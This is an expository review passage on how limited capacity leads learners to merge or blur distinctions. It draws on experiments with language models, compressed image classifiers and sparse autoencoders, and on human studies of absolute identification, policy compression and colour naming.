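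In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The problem is worse when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They therefore propose using the training loss to select data and limit the number of facts.

Wang and colleagues stress that rank is only a proxy for memory. A higher rank may also make facts easier to learn, and their training was short. Qwen3-8B was trained on each fact 20 times (two sentences, repeated ten times), compared with the 1,000 exposures Allen-Zhu and Li used to fill their models. Guo and Li's rank-4 adapters stored about 35,000 bits in a much smaller model, while 8,192 random digits take only about 27,000. The tasks differ, but the rank-4 adapter for Qwen3-8B probably failed at 8,192 facts partly because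 it had not learned them properly, not just because it had run out of room.

The error rate also depends on how a question is worded. In a 32-billion-parameter model with 2,048 added facts, it was 5% for direct questions, 20% for paraphrases and 24% for questions that expressed the relation differently. When the model got a reworded question wrong, it often still had information about the answer, because it answered the direct question correctly. An error on one form of question is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the fact.

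Models could also handle more questions before failing when the answers shared structure. In one condition, each independent fact determined the answers to about ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error in this condition was 9%, compared with 45% when every answer was independent. With 28,672 questions, it was 56%, compared with 87%.

But the structure helped less than in the theory, where the learner already knows the rules that connect the answers. The 28,672 connected questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts, yet the model's error on them was higher than on 8,192 unrelated questions. The model had to learn the connections as well as the facts, and it may have stored some of the connected answers separately.

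### Which objective leads to which response

An overloaded model can store every fact badly, store a few well, or accept false statements along with the true ones. Which of these is best depends on the scoring rule.

If the score is the number of right answers and wrong answers lose no points, the learner with 160 bits and 500 facts does best by spreading its memory over all of them, which gives about 174 right answers. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses a point and the learner may decline to answer. If it spreads its memory and answers everything, it gets about 174 right and 326 wrong, a score of about −152. If it stores 48 facts exactly and declines the other questions, it scores 48. A scoring rule that rewards declining over guessing therefore favours storing a few facts well.

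If all facts are equally common, log loss on the answers, which is close to how language models normally train, doesn't favour storing some facts almost exactly over storing a little about each. The 500 answers contain about 1,661 bits, so a learner that stores 160 of them has a total loss of at least 1,501 bits. It can reach this minimum by storing 48 facts almost exactly or by spreading the 160 bits across all 500. Morris and colleagues found that overloaded models divided their memory about equally, so with ten times as much data they stored a tenth as much information about each item. With random strings, this even split presumably comes from the training method, since the objective doesn't require it.

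The choice is clearer when some facts are more common than others. Storing one bit about a fact that comes up ten times as often reduces the loss ten times as much. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares the best learner to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their size until it is full. In this theory, a body of facts becomes worth storing only once it is frequent enough or the model is large enough. Log loss with unequal frequencies can therefore lead a model to store a few facts well and the rest not at all.

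When a model has to judge whether statements are true and the penalty is log loss, its best response is to accept some false ones. The weight given to errors on facts relative to errors on non-facts can still affect how much memory the model devotes to the task. In one pair of runs by Guo and Li, the losses reached with equal weights would require at least 1.61 bits of memory per fact, and an ideal model using that much would accept 33% of non-facts. With four times the weight on facts, the figures were 1.31 bits and 40%. Guo and Li therefore suggest putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts during training.

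The models in these experiments saw a new set of labelled non-facts at every step, whereas language models learn mostly by predicting text and see few statements labelled as false. The experiments support the theorem's account of how their training objective affects a small memory, but they don't measure how many of language models' everyday errors have this cause.

### From random facts to real knowledge

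Random facts are the hardest to fit in a limited memory because a model can't replace them with a general rule. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, models given more than they could memorise stored less about individual passages and became better at predicting new ones. The researchers suggest that a model without enough capacity to memorise each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn patterns.

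In one model trained mainly on English and given more text than it could store, the most thoroughly memorised passages tended to contain rare words, often from other languages. The model could reproduce a whole Japanese passage when prompted with a single token. A model trained on real text may therefore lose many ordinary details while keeping a few unusual ones almost perfectly.

Real text can also leave less memory for random facts, since grammar and other regularities are stored in the same parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much useless text. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much about the people as they did without the useless text. After 1,000 exposures, the reduction was a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful passages with a special token cut the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.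 Much of the loss therefore came from how the models learned, not from a fixed limit on how much they could store.

A language model's errors on rare facts may not be due to limited capacity. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues that used 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in its training data. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 500 million bits. The profiles would take up only 200 million bits even at 500 bits each, so the model probably had room for facts that it had seen too rarely to learn.

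## Comparisons between trained models of different sizes

Released models of different sizes usually also differ in design, training data and training length, unlike the models in controlled experiments. If a larger model keeps a distinction that a smaller one merges, any of these differences, rather than size, could be the reason.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small language models descriptions of 200 objects without the objects' names, and measured how well a model's internal state after a description matched its state after a paraphrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, SmolLM2-1.7B averaged 0.78 for objects it could not name and 0.93 for comparable objects it could. The larger Phi-3-mini showed no such gap.

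One possible explanation is that a small model represents an object and its name in overlapping directions, so it tends to lose both together, while a larger model can keep them apart. Cárdenas Piepereit offers this only as a conjecture. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and numerical precision, and the gap in SmolLM2 may be due to chance. A better test would compare models of several sizes from one family, for example from about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

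### Facts that only larger models recall

Another approach is to compare many models so that their other differences partly average out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, since revised) covers 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. The scores exclude 89 questions that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

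The share of right answers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On the fitted line, a model with a billion parameters gets about 24% right and one with a trillion gets about 72%. Size explains 91% of the variance in scores, but estimates of individual models' sizes from their scores are wrong by more than a factor of two for 28% of the models. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that size explained 98% of the variance in accuracy on rare facts within a single model family, BLOOM.

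The questions have seven levels of difficulty, and model size matters most at the middle levels. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 30 points at the fourth level, compared with 7 at the easiest, where small models already do well, and 2 at the hardest, where even the largest models mostly fail. The steady rise in the overall score therefore combines several steeper rises, each at a different model size.

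Better training methods don't seem to explain the trend. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size, even though models of a given size improved by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Many of the models use only some of their parameters for each word. For these, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use, as one would expect if storage rather than computation limits recall.

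But size may also affect how quickly a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Chang and colleagues, who found that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts more effectively during training than models with 1 billion. Storage may therefore not be the only limit.

How a model answers also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, but the newer model declined to answer 85% of the fifth-level questions and the older one only 15%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points when it could reason before answering, so it had probably stored many facts that it failed to state without reasoning.

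Some errors look more like merging. After adjusting for citation counts, models recognised 23% of computer scientists with common East Asian names, compared with 45% of those with unusual names. If several people share a name, a model may mix up information about them. But some of the questions were ambiguous, which may account for some of the errors.

The study can't show that larger models keep everything that smaller ones keep. Its author sorted the questions by difficulty using six reference models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. He took this as a sign that the answer was ambiguous. That may often be true, but the same rule would also have removed any question about a fact that a larger model had lost.

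### What networks lose when researchers shrink them

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by shrinking a single network. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) did both to image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and checked which classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from the full networks'.

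| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a new majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

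Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only four points, but some classes did relatively better and a smaller number did much worse. Quantization affected the classes more uniformly, even with 8-bit weights.

The lower figures in the table need some caution. The statistical test had a 5% threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes should pass it by chance, and only 58 passed after 16-bit rounding. The same rounding barely changed overall accuracy, yet it changed the majority answer for about 2,000 of the 50,000 images. Many of these were presumably near-ties. The effects of heavy pruning are far too large to be explained by chance or near-ties.

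Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images. About 44% of the images whose majority answer changed required a choice between closely related classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. The images whose answer changed were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate label. Even the full networks classified only about 40% of them correctly. So pruning mostly removed distinctions that the networks had been making unreliably, and many of these were between similar things. Lower penalties for confusing similar things can't explain this, because the accuracy score counted all mistakes equally.

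A pruned network may not lose the same things as a network that was small from the start, because it had many more weights during training. Hooker and colleagues note that small networks trained from scratch had so far performed worse than large ones pruned to the same size. Pruning studies may therefore underestimate how much a small network merges distinctions.

Language models may lose rare facts in a similar way. A 2026 review by Badhe and colleagues, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites, lists compression after training as one cause. Rounding weights to 4 bits reduced how much Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored, but the facts were all equally common, so this result can't show whether rare facts are lost first.

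### Compression per dimension

Larger models can also compress more in one sense while keeping more distinctions overall. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. He recorded their internal states as they read 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and estimated how evenly those states spread in different directions. To compare models of different widths, he divided each layer into pieces of 32 dimensions, which gave 4 pieces per layer in the smallest model and 160 in the largest.

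The states across the whole layer spread out more as the models grew. But within each piece, the spread began to shrink in the largest models, and the model with 12 billion parameters ended up close to the one with 14 million. Conklin compares this to a code with a smaller alphabet and longer messages. Two letters from an alphabet of 26 can form 676 messages, while ten binary digits can form 1,024, although each digit carries much less information than a letter. Similarly, a layer with 160 pieces can distinguish far more situations than a layer with 4, even if each piece varies no more.

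The larger Pythia models separated more contexts. Conklin measured this by checking whether the states for different pairs and triples of consecutive words occupied different regions, so that "bank" after "river", for example, would be apart from "bank" after "savings".

The Pythia models differ in both depth and width, so Conklin also compared versions of BERT, an older language model, that differ in only one of the two. Increasing the width from 128 to 768 separated word pairs and triples more clearly, while increasing the number of layers from 2 to 12 had no clear effect. This is consistent with the toy network results, where extra width gave features room to spread out.

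Both changes made the regions for different single words overlap more, so on this measure a larger model separates words less cleanly than a smaller one. This overlap can increase without the model merging the words, because a word's state varies more when it depends more on the surrounding words, which expands its region into those of other words. Two states that fall in the same region of one 32-dimensional piece can also differ in the other pieces.

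### Agreement with human categories

If small models simply had coarser categories than large ones, we might expect large models to match human categories better. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* with more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They then sorted each model's representations of these items into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured how well the clusters matched those categories. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

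All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler models that assign each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best scores of some large models.

The difference may come more from the type of model than from its size. BERT is an encoder, which uses the text on both sides of a word, while most of the large models are decoders, which predict the next word from the text before it. Hardly any large encoders exist, so Shani and colleagues could not compare the two types at the same size across the whole range.

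A low score also doesn't show that a model has merged anything. Suppose a model represents both what an orange is and what colour it is. If colour has a larger effect on the model's internal state, the clustering method may group the orange with a carrot and a basketball, although the model can still tell fruit from vegetables. The researchers also choose the number of clusters. The test therefore shows which similarities most influence a model's representations, not which distinctions the model has lost.

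Shani and colleagues also asked whether the models, like people, represented some members of a category as more typical than others. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In the models' input layers, typicality correlated with human ratings at 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders. They conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result.

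This conclusion seems too strong. It rests partly on a score that adds the number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster to the spread of items within each cluster, with lower scores counting as more efficient. Clusters computed from the models scored lower than human categories. But the clustering method minimises that spread, so its clusters have an advantage over human categories, which weren't chosen to fit a language model's internal space. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a difference between people and models, though they don't show that the models merged the robin with the penguin.

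### Storing the same content more than once

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models often store the same content separately for each form it comes in. Limited capacity should instead make an agent merge differences that don't matter, such as whether a text gives a fact in English or in Swahili.

In the main experiment, they gave a language model two to eight complete copies of its vocabulary. Every text used one copy throughout, so "apple" might be token 500 in one text and token 16,884 in another. The copies followed exactly the same patterns, so a model that recognised this could learn them all at once, but the trained models mostly failed to. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy as it did with one. Even after very long training, models with more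 copies made worse predictions at every size from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters.

When Howe and Wingate started training with identical representations for all the copies of a word, the extra copies did no harm, even though training could have separated these representations again. The models therefore had enough capacity for a shared representation, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

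Showing the models how the copies corresponded helped surprisingly little. Howe and Wingate added examples in which the same passage appeared in two copies of the vocabulary, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but usually kept storing the copies separately. At about 1 billion parameters, translation examples never helped a model with two copies. With eight copies, they cut the excess loss from about 0.4 nats to about 0.2, but only once they made up at least half of the training data. A model with 15 million parameters also improved with eight copies but not with two. The models may have begun to share storage between copies because eight copies put more pressure on capacity than two, but Howe and Wingate don't identify the cause.

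Real differences in form can have similar effects. In another experiment, a model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people. When trained only on biographies, it recalled 84% of the facts. When also trained on the same facts as questions and answers, it answered nearly all the questions correctly, but its recall in the biography format fell to 19%. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised biography recall to 52%. The two formats had been competing for the same parameters. Someone who tested only the biographies would have concluded that the model had lost most of the facts.

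Howe and Wingate also trained models with 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese. Early in training, a shared vocabulary gave only slightly better results than separate ones, so the models seemed to be learning the two languages mostly separately. The larger models had seen too little text for a firm conclusion, and Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the whole effect might disappear at larger scales.

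These results weaken the idea that a small model is just a coarser version of a large one. A small model can keep a distinction it would do better to merge, and so lack room for distinctions that matter. Agents in the theoretical models never make this mistake because they use their limited memory as well as possible.

### Why a larger dictionary finds finer features

A more direct approach would be to list the features that each model represents and compare the lists. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the internal states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. If x is an internal state, the autoencoder computes

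f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x′ = W₂f + b₂.

The list f has one entry for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, and σ sets nearly all the entries to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x′ is a sum of a few of these directions plus a constant. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature to try to work out what it stands for.

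The researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects what they find. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how a feature for punctuation marks in a small dictionary can split into separate features for full stops, commas and question marks in a larger one. They also trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model that had learned from children's stories. The 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

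The language model was the same in both cases, and the larger dictionary gave a more detailed description of the same internal states. The model hadn't learned to distinguish Lily from other girls between the two measurements, or stopped treating Lily as a girl's name. So if researchers use a small dictionary for a small model and a large dictionary for a large one, they may find finer features in the large model even if both models make exactly the same distinctions.

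Splitting occurs because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once. When the text contains a comma, one feature for "comma" can replace two features for "punctuation" and "comma". Bussmann and colleagues reduce the problem by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the internal state by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. The general features then have to remain useful without the specific ones.

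*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) suggests that features are more stable than these examples imply. It compares dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two fixed models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary. Two features matched if their directions were within about 45° of each other, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

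They also found that a general feature can disappear and come back. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, because more specific features, such as those for "ab" and "ap", replaced it, but it returned in the largest dictionaries. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones, the general feature no longer became harder to find. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few features to be active at once.

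The dictionaries are themselves limited learners with the same data and the same objective, so they offer a fairly clean comparison of different sizes. The dictionary with 4,096 features merged mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films into one feature, while the largest dictionary had separate features for them. But about 30% of the smaller dictionary's features had no close match in at least one larger dictionary.

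### Whether larger models converge

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, models' representations become more alike as the models get larger. If so, smaller models' representations might roughly approximate a shared end point. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but researchers can test it more directly because it concerns the representations of trained networks.

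Huh and colleagues gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the items closest to each other in one model were also closest in the other. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

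Tests of this kind also need a correction for size. Suppose a researcher calls two models similar if a linear formula can turn the first one's internal states into the second one's. A layer with 5,120 dimensions gives the formula 5,120 adjustable weights for each number it has to predict, which is generally enough to fit any set of up to 5,120 examples perfectly, even if the models have nothing in common. Wider models would then look more alike simply because the formula has more weights. To avoid this, the researcher has to test the formula on new examples or compare its fit with the fit between unrelated representations of the same width.

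Even real convergence would not show that larger models keep all the distinctions smaller ones make. Two large models could become more alike by dropping the same distinction, or could agree about common things and still differ about rare ones. When two models from different developers both got a harder question in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer, whereas versions of one model with the same weights often did. Models that agree on the facts they know can therefore still fill the gaps differently.

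## Experiments on people and comparisons between species

Researchers can change how many things a person has to tell apart, how long the person has to respond, and how much a right answer is worth, though they can't add memory as they can to a neural network. The oldest experiments of this kind test absolute judgement, in which someone hears or sees one thing at a time and has to name it with nothing to compare it to.

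### Naming tones and lengths

The psychologist George Miller reviewed the early experiments in 1956. In one, Irwin Pollack played listeners single tones from a set that differed only in pitch and asked them to identify each one. They never confused tones from a set of two or three and rarely from a set of four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. As the set grew from 2 tones to 14, the information needed to identify a tone rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the mutual information between the tones and the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly.

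Miller found similar limits for other senses:

| What people judged | Bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |
| Loudness and pitch together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six properties of a sound together | 7.2 | 150 |

For judgements of a single property, the average was 2.6 bits, and the results ranged from 1.6 to 3.9.

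The precision of the ear can't explain the limit for pitch. People can tell apart two tones played one after the other even when the tones are much closer together than those in Pollack's sets. Pollack also changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, which hardly affected the result. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not identify all ten when he combined them.

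Adding properties raised the total information listeners picked up but lowered their accuracy for each property. Listeners got about 1.2 bits per property from the sounds with six properties, roughly half the figure for loudness alone. Miller suggested that evolution may have favoured knowing a little about many things over knowing a lot about a few.

A listener who sorts 14 tones into six groups and one whose answers scatter around the right tone can both have a limit of 2.5 bits, so the limit alone doesn't show which is happening. The second listener has blurred the tones without merging any of them exactly, as with the unreliable memory cell in the Tiger problem.

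### What practice changes

For decades, practice seemed to make little difference. *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which 12,000 trials and cash incentives improved performance by only 8.5%. It also recounts that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky shut himself in a soundproof booth for days to practise identifying tones, and hardly improved.

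In Dodds and colleagues' own experiment, participants practised with 30 lines of different lengths for ten days, making about 6,000 judgements each. The information in their answers rose by about 0.8 bits, equivalent to distinguishing 1.7 times as many categories, and was still rising when the experiment ended. To check whether participants were judging length against the edges of the screen, the researchers repeated the test in a dark room with pairs of dots, and practice still added 0.55 bits.

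In a larger set of experiments, 22 of 58 people learned to identify more stimuli than the nine at the top of Miller's range of "seven, plus or minus two". The best reached the equivalent of 17.5 stimuli, or about 4.1 bits, after roughly ten hours of practice. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2010), who report these results in *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data*, considered whether line length might involve two properties, which would make the lines easier to identify. They asked 27 other people to rate how similar pairs of lines looked. The ratings were consistent with a single property but did not rule out a second.

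Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2011) found in *Increasing Capacity* that practice improved judgements of length, slope and pitch, but not loudness. People who started out better also gained more. The early figures therefore partly reflect how much people had practised, and with which stimuli, so they can't all be fixed limits of the brain.

### Judging each stimulus against the last

The limit may also come from how people make the judgement, and not from a shortage of room for categories. In *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, Laming (2023) argues that people can't judge a loudness by itself. They compare it with the previous one, and the comparison becomes less reliable as the difference grows. In his model, before some corrections, the answer on trial n is

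Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + Bₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + εₙ,

where S is the position of the stimulus in the set, B is a multiplier that varies randomly from trial to trial, and ε is a smaller random error. Suppose B has a standard deviation of 0.2. A step of one position then adds a typical error of 0.2 positions, while a step of nine adds 1.8. A larger set has more large steps, so it produces more mistakes even if the person remembers all the labels.

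Laming tested four people on ten loudness levels, with 3,000 trials in each condition. When the same tone came twice in a row without feedback, people's two answers correlated at 0.52 to 0.74. The correlation was much lower when the two tones were far apart in loudness. He also cites an experiment that used every stimulus equally often but controlled the order. People were most accurate when successive stimuli were close together and least accurate when they were far apart. If people simply had a fixed number of categories, the order should not matter.

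The effect of order is hard to explain by storage alone, but four people are a small sample, and other researchers dispute that purely relative judgement can explain all the results. The model also doesn't apply to everything people identify. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* points out that people can identify only a handful of line lengths but thousands of letters and words.

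### Choosing actions with fewer bits

People may also save capacity by letting their actions depend less on the situation. The complexity of a policy is the mutual information between situations and actions, so someone who does the same thing in every situation has a policy complexity of zero. Policy compression means accepting less reward to lower this complexity.

Suppose a person sees one of three pictures, equally often, and must press the right key for each. If every picture has its own key, a perfect policy needs log2 3 = 1.58 bits. If two of the pictures share a key, a perfect policy needs 0.92 bits. Always pressing the shared key needs 0 bits and is right 67% of the time. With 0.45 bits, the best policy is right 90% of the time. It wrongly presses the shared key for the third picture 21% of the time, but wrongly presses the third picture's key for the other two only 4% of the time.

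The mistakes are lopsided because the best policy under a limit on complexity favours the actions a person takes most often. This policy follows the rule in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, where the probability of an action depends on its value and on a prior weight for habit, and the best prior weight is how often the person takes that action overall. Samuel Gershman used this result to explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless of the situation. A person with limited capacity should show this tendency even if he uses that capacity as well as possible.

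Gershman first tested the theory on existing data from 91 people in a learning task and 1,000 people playing an online game. People earned close to the maximum possible for the complexity of their policies, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.96 between predicted and actual reward. Those with the simplest policies fell furthest short of that maximum. These correlations are fairly weak evidence for the theory, since almost anyone who pays more attention to the situation will earn more. The theory's prediction that people will be biased towards common actions is more specific.

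Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, designed three tasks to look for this bias. Two hundred people learned online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures:

- In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rare picture, they tended to press the common picture's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to pay. The effect was small.
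- In the second, two of the pictures each had two keys that always paid, and one of these keys also worked for the third picture. People preferred the shared key. Compared with a version where each picture had its own key, they earned more with a less complex policy.
- In the third, two pictures shared a key and people had either two seconds or one to respond. With one second, their policies became simpler and they earned less. They also pressed the shared key more often for the picture that needed a different one, while the corresponding errors for the other two pictures did not increase.

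The second task is perhaps the clearest case. People lost no reward by choosing the shared key, and doing so let them treat all three pictures alike. Two standard learning models that don't penalise complex policies predicted no preference between the two keys. In the third task, only one kind of error became more common, which a general increase in carelessness would not explain.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports a similar effect in another experiment. People earned less and repeated their previous choices more when they had less than 400 milliseconds to choose among four options.

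The evidence on memory load is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned different numbers of pictures. The bias was present for every number of pictures and grew slightly, though not steadily, as the number increased. Fang and Sims argue that an earlier version of the model fails to explain why people learn less efficiently when there are more pictures.

Policy complexity also doesn't show where the information was lost. Someone may press the wrong key because they confused either two pictures or the keys that go with them. Hamidi, Bányai and Wu, in *One bottleneck is not enough*, simulated learners with a separate limit on each step and found that extra capacity for one step could not make up for a shortage in the other. If an experiment records only the pictures shown and the keys pressed, researchers could mistake one shortage for the other.

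### Unable or unwilling

People may use few bits of information because they can't use more, or because using more takes effort. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, using four experiments on about 470 people in total.

In the first experiment, each block of trials lasted three minutes, with a pause of zero, half a second or two seconds between trials. With no pause, a quick answer leaves time for more trials, so it can be better to think less about each one. People did use simpler policies when the pause was shorter. In the second and third experiments, they used more complex policies when there were more pictures to respond to. Policy complexity still rose from six pictures to seven, so people had apparently not reached a ceiling.

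The fourth experiment kept the length of each trial fixed and varied the pay for a right answer, which was usually either 2.5 cents or a hundredth of that. People used more complex policies when the pay was higher, so their policies at the lower pay were less complex than they could manage.

People used simpler policies than would have earned them the most, even after allowing for the time that thinking takes. Liu and colleagues compared models with no penalty for complexity, the same penalty for each bit, or a larger penalty for each bit than for the one before. The model with the rising penalty fitted best in all four experiments. If it is right, people will usually stop adding complexity well before they reach any hard limit, because the effort becomes too great. That would make the limit very difficult to measure.

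However, the estimate of this cost depends on how much people value a right answer. In the low-pay condition, people would have earned less than a cent more for a perfect performance than for no effort, yet they still tried. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues had to assume that these people valued a right answer at 75% of what it was worth in the high-pay condition, a figure the researchers chose after the fact.

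The causes of differences between groups are also ambiguous. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, found that patients used simpler policies than healthy people, but both groups seemed to lie on the same curve relating reward to complexity. The patients might have had less capacity, or they might have found it more tiring to use.

### Paying to avoid extra memory states

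Economists have studied the effort of keeping track of memory states more directly. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out rules and then measured how much they would give up to avoid carrying them out again. Each rule specified how to respond to a series of letters. Two of the rules, listed in the online appendix to Oprea's paper, work as follows:

- Choose x until the letter a appears, then choose y for the rest of the round.
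- Choose x until the letter a appears, choose x once more, then choose y for the rest of the round.

The first rule requires two memory states and the second requires three, although both have only two possible responses. Under the second rule, a person who has just seen an a must choose x, as before, but must also remember that the next choice is different. For the same reason, the agent counting people in a room needed separate states for histories that required the same answer.

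People gave up money to avoid complex rules, and the number of states was one of the things that made a rule complex. Oprea found that the amount they gave up also depended on their experience with the rule, how he presented it, and whether they carried it out in their heads or physically. None of these factors changes the number of states, which is a property of the rule.

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether the effort of keeping track of states changes which procedures people choose. Their participants repeatedly picked between options with uncertain payoffs. The best procedure required them to track several states, but most people used simpler ones, which often earned less. When a computer tracked and organised past events for them, they switched to the best procedures.

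This is unusually good evidence that people merge histories to save memory, because the task and the payoffs stayed the same, and people evidently could work out a good procedure once they no longer had to keep track of the past. It suggests that they were avoiding the effort of remembering rather than running out of memory states, since a person who can follow a conversation has far more than four. The theoretical learners with a few states model how much memory someone devotes to a task rather than how much they have.

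### Languages with few colour words

Languages also merge distinctions. Many use one word for both green and blue, while Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether languages merge colours efficiently, using data on how people name 330 colour samples in English and in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies.

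They treated naming as a form of lossy compression. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The complexity of the naming system is the mutual information between colours and words, and its accuracy is how much information the words give the listener about the colour. Each level of complexity has a maximum accuracy, as with the rate-distortion function.

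Languages with few colour words and languages with many both came close to this limit, and differed mainly in how much complexity they used for extra accuracy. The best systems also had gradual boundaries between words, as real languages do. Shifting a language's categories around the colour circle, which keeps the number of words the same, usually made the language less efficient.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the assumed model of how similar colours look and on an estimate of how often people need to talk about each one. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated that frequency from the naming data. A separate measurement of how often speakers mention each colour would be stronger evidence.

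Languages with more colour words often subdivide the categories of those with fewer, as when a word for green and blue splits in two, but they also differ in other ways. In the theory, as the best system becomes more complex, some categories split, while others appear in regions that people had named inconsistently and take colours from several neighbouring categories.

Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, is a clear exception to nesting. It has five basic colour words, compared with eleven in English. In *Color Categories Are Not Universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) report that *nol* covers blue and much of green, while *wor* covers yellow, orange, brown and some yellowish greens. The boundary between the two runs through the middle of what English speakers call green, so Berinmo separates some colours that English merges, even though it has fewer colour words.

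Roberson and colleagues also found that Berinmo speakers remembered colours better across the boundary between *nol* and *wor* than across the one between green and blue, while English speakers showed the opposite pattern. But people can still see differences that their language doesn't name. A small colour vocabulary limits what a speaker can tell a listener in one word, but it doesn't mean the speaker has less memory. A community may have few colour words because its members seldom need more.

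### Small brains and large ones

Brain size varies far more between species than anything researchers can change in an experiment on people. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has fewer than a million neurons, while a human brain has about 85 billion. If smaller brains had to merge the distinctions that larger ones keep, we might expect bees to have a much narrower range of behaviour than mammals.

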